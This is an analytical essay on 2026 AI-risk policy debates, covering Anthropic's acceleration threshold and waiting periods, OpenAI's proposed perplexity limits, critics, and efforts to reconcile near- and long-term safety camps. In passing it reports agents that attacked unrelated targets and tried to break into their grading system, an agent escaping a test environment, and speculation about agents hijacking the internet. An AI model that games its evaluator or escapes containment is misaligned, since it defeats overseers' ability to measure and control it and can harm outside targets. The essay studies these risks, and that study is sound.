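The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by more than a hundred experts led by Bengio, takes no position on which risks should come first. It lists loss of control as one of several risks, along with cyberattacks, unreliable systems and effects on work. It notes that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others think the probability is modest but the harm so severe that it deserves attention. The writers judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but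 were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously.

This is the weak form, and it is careful about uncertainty. The report is already dated in one respect, because it came out before the break-ins and the acceleration of the following months. It describes expert disagreement neutrally, but its choice of risks also matters. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability and drops the section on bias that the 2025 edition had.

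Pope Leo XIV took a different starting point. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). Putting the person first gives reasons to oppose both a machine takeover and degrading uses of AI that threaten nobody's life. This view is incompatible with the strong form, because it holds that a person's dignity would matter even if it had no effect on humanity's survival.

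### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

None of these documents defines how fast is too fast. Anthropic attempted a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out capability thresholds and how the company plans to deal with them. Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, which includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". To meet it, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to its research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

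Suppose the old record was 10 points a year on a capability index. A rise to 20 points a year would meet the threshold if AI agents were plausibly responsible, but not if the company had only bought chips at a much faster rate.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

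By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

Cotra's reading seems more natural. The threshold covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. A company that thinks it may be about to cross the threshold is very close to having crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 can't settle the matter, because METR's estimates have a much wider margin of error than that. A threshold this precise is useful only if somebody decides in advance how to handle imprecise measurements.

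Crossing the line doesn't automatically stop training. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, and switched to a policy that relies mainly on published safety goals and regular risk reports. If the danger grows, the company mainly has to explain it and describe what it is doing about it. Outsiders can criticise that explanation, but they have less to criticise when the company can redact the evidence, as it did with METR's assessment.

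Anthropic has also proposed measures that outsiders could follow over time. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help show whether oversight is keeping up with automation, which a single measure of speed can't do.

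### Slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's chief executive went further than the policy in September, when he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

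Amodei argues that more capable agents with those agents' faults could do catastrophic damage, though he doesn't claim that the earlier agents nearly destroyed humanity. He says that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a much smaller disaster than extinction, and it needs fewer steps. The agents would have to be better at hacking and no better behaved, but they wouldn't need to overpower every government.

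He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 there was plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a delay is always worthwhile. It also sets a standard for the companies, since a slowdown helps only if they spend the time on safety.

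Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He still opposes a complete halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

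In January, Amodei (2026) used *The Adolescence of Technology* to criticise "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He blamed sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He therefore accepts the middle form of the framing but rejects much of the campaigning that made it famous.

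The November essay proposes five elements for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, and "speed limits" on self-improvement, which are waiting periods before a company may use its newest model to help improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, which it said had freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Amodei said the delay was voluntary and not prompted by any incident.

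A waiting period sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, but a short minimum still allows very rapid growth. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude would reach a dangerous level six generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add between one year and a year and a half.

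Even the 12 weeks may overstate the delay, because the rule restrains only the newest model. Older models and human researchers can keep improving capabilities during the wait. Häggström compares the policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop. His criticism is fair if the danger is as near as he thinks. The 14-day wait has some value as a test of whether a company can keep such a rule, and Amodei says it may get longer, but it would do very little to slow an intelligence explosion.

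### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, the day news organisations reported Anthropic's waiting period, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of restriction, with limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to set these limits and to keep building AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one.

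OpenAI justifies the limits by warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This reasoning doesn't depend on machines having bad goals, so it skips the third step of the survival argument and is closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

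OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or the penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but it can't restrain anyone until the limit is defined and someone is responsible for checking compliance.

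OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, which is e raised to the power of the average pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.22 gives about 1.25. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so better prediction is the best guide to the field's progress. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

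A clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that the limit would still apply if a company found a more efficient training method and built a stronger model with the same chips. This matters if AI is speeding up the search for efficient methods, which is one possible explanation of the sevenfold change in slope that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's figures.

Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties: companies' scores are hard to compare, a score doesn't show what a model can actually do, it ignores improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would give it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite,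 yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this, but there may be subtler ways to cheat, and some ordinary changes to training would be hard to distinguish from cheating.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call an overhang. Suppose a limit holds for a year while researchers keep finding better training methods, and the unused methods would together make training four times as efficient. When the limit ends, or when one company breaks it, the next model can use all of those improvements at once. The delay would then lead to the kind of sudden jump it was meant to prevent. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still think the limit as it stands would do more good than harm, because it gains time and gives companies a standard to improve on.

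Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica reports, Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the wait finding better training methods. The first is more serious for safety, because reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that developers didn't intend. Lorica suggests watching how much of the work of building models is done by AI, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as any measure of performance.

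Mowshowitz thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters but is still highly useful, particularly for comparing models from the same company. This seems right. Perplexity could be one of several measures in an agreement, but a company that met only a perplexity limit could still build something much more dangerous than its rivals expected.

### Turning the warnings against the companies

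Critics on the left have often treated talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, but some now use AI companies' own warnings. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the argument in its title. It asks why private companies should have so much power over the future when AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it kills everyone.

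In late 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders similarly combined the two kinds of concern. He cited fears of superintelligence escaping human control alongside job losses and the power of technology billionaires, and called for a moratorium on new data centres.

Company leaders who believe their own warnings about AI are endangering people who never agreed to the risk, and those who don't are misleading the public. Amodei answers that other people would build AI anyway and that a careful company can reduce the total danger. His answer depends on the empirical claims that Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer and that it doesn't speed up its rivals by more than it restrains them. He admits that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Even if he is right, critics can accept his reasons for wanting safer AI and still deny that a private company should decide how much risk the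 public takes.

### Twelve positions compared

| Programme | Year | Stance | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel | 2009 | Rejection | An explosion and large-scale loss of control are unlikely |
| Asilomar principles | 2017 | Weak form | Nobody agrees on AI's limits, and effort should match expected impact |
| EU expert group | 2019 | Weak form | Long-term dangers are uncertain but could be very large |
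| UNESCO recommendation | 2021 | Rejection by omission | None; human rights and dignity are the focus |
| Pause letter | 2023 | Middle form | Companies are racing to build systems they can't control |
| Reply by Gebru and colleagues | 2023 | Rejection | The harms come from what companies do now |
| Extinction statement | 2023 | Middle form | None; a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence statement | 2025 | Middle form | Dangers range from lost freedom to extinction |
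| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Weak form | Experts disagree on the likelihood, but the harm could be severe |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | 2026 | Rejection of the strong form | The human person comes first |
| Anthropic's pacing plan | 2026 | Middle form | AI is speeding up AI research faster than safeguards improve |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | 2026 | Middle form | Even well-aligned AI could be beyond human control |

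None of the twelve adopts the strong form. A public programme needs support from people with different concerns, and few of them would sign a text that treated their cause as important only when it affected human survival. The strong form is easier to find in statements by individuals, such as Tegmark's remark that other issues cease to matter once everyone is dead.

Only Anthropic's plan is based mainly on the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. The other programmes that made catastrophe a priority cited competition between companies or the difficulty of controlling AI, or gave no reason. Refuting the case for an intelligence explosion would therefore not undermine most of these positions.

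### Attempts to join the camps

Several researchers have argued that the two camps needn't compete. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division a mistake, because the two sets of problems overlap. Methods for finding out why a system refused someone a loan may also help to reveal what a more powerful system is planning. The rules governments make for today's AI will also affect which rules they can make later. Regulators who have never had access to lending software will have little experience to draw on when they want to inspect a model that can improve itself.

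Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued a year later that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several different questions, including how capable the systems are, how certain the harm is and how extreme it would be. An autonomous weapon built with existing technology could cause extreme harm soon, which people will miss if they assume that all extreme harms are in the distant future. Some future systems may cause only ordinary harms.

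Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more political solution in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure without having to agree on the reasons for it. For example, a trade union and a safety researcher might both want outside inspectors in AI companies, the union to protect workers and the researcher to catch deceptive models.

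When people support a policy for different reasons, their agreement can break down as soon as they have to decide the details. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are a good test of this. Both camps have reasons to want evaluators with access and a right to publish. But somebody still has to write the evaluators' instructions, and a team that looks only for dangerous acceleration will not discover that a model gives worse mortgage advice to black customers.

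In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended separating the evaluation of a risk from the politics around it. How likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions from who gains influence when newspapers report it. Their advice would have improved much of the argument in September 2026, when people answered claims about danger with claims about marketing, though both could have been true. It won't end the disagreement, because people who agree on every probability could still disagree about how to divide the money.

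In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 safety research papers and found much work on practical faults in existing systems, such as models being fooled by small changes to an input. They warned that equating safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who care about these faults, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt that risk to resist useful safety measures.

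Their evidence undermines the idea that safety research has always been about extinction, but it doesn't show that the two camps study the same harms. Very few of the safety papers in Silva's larger collection mention race or direct effects on society. Techniques for finding hidden behaviour in a model can help victims of discrimination, but only if someone uses them to look for it.

All these proposals work best when one measure serves several purposes, as better access for inspectors does. They help much less when a foundation with a million pounds must choose between funding an audit of a hospital's triage software and funding research on how to keep control of self-improving systems.
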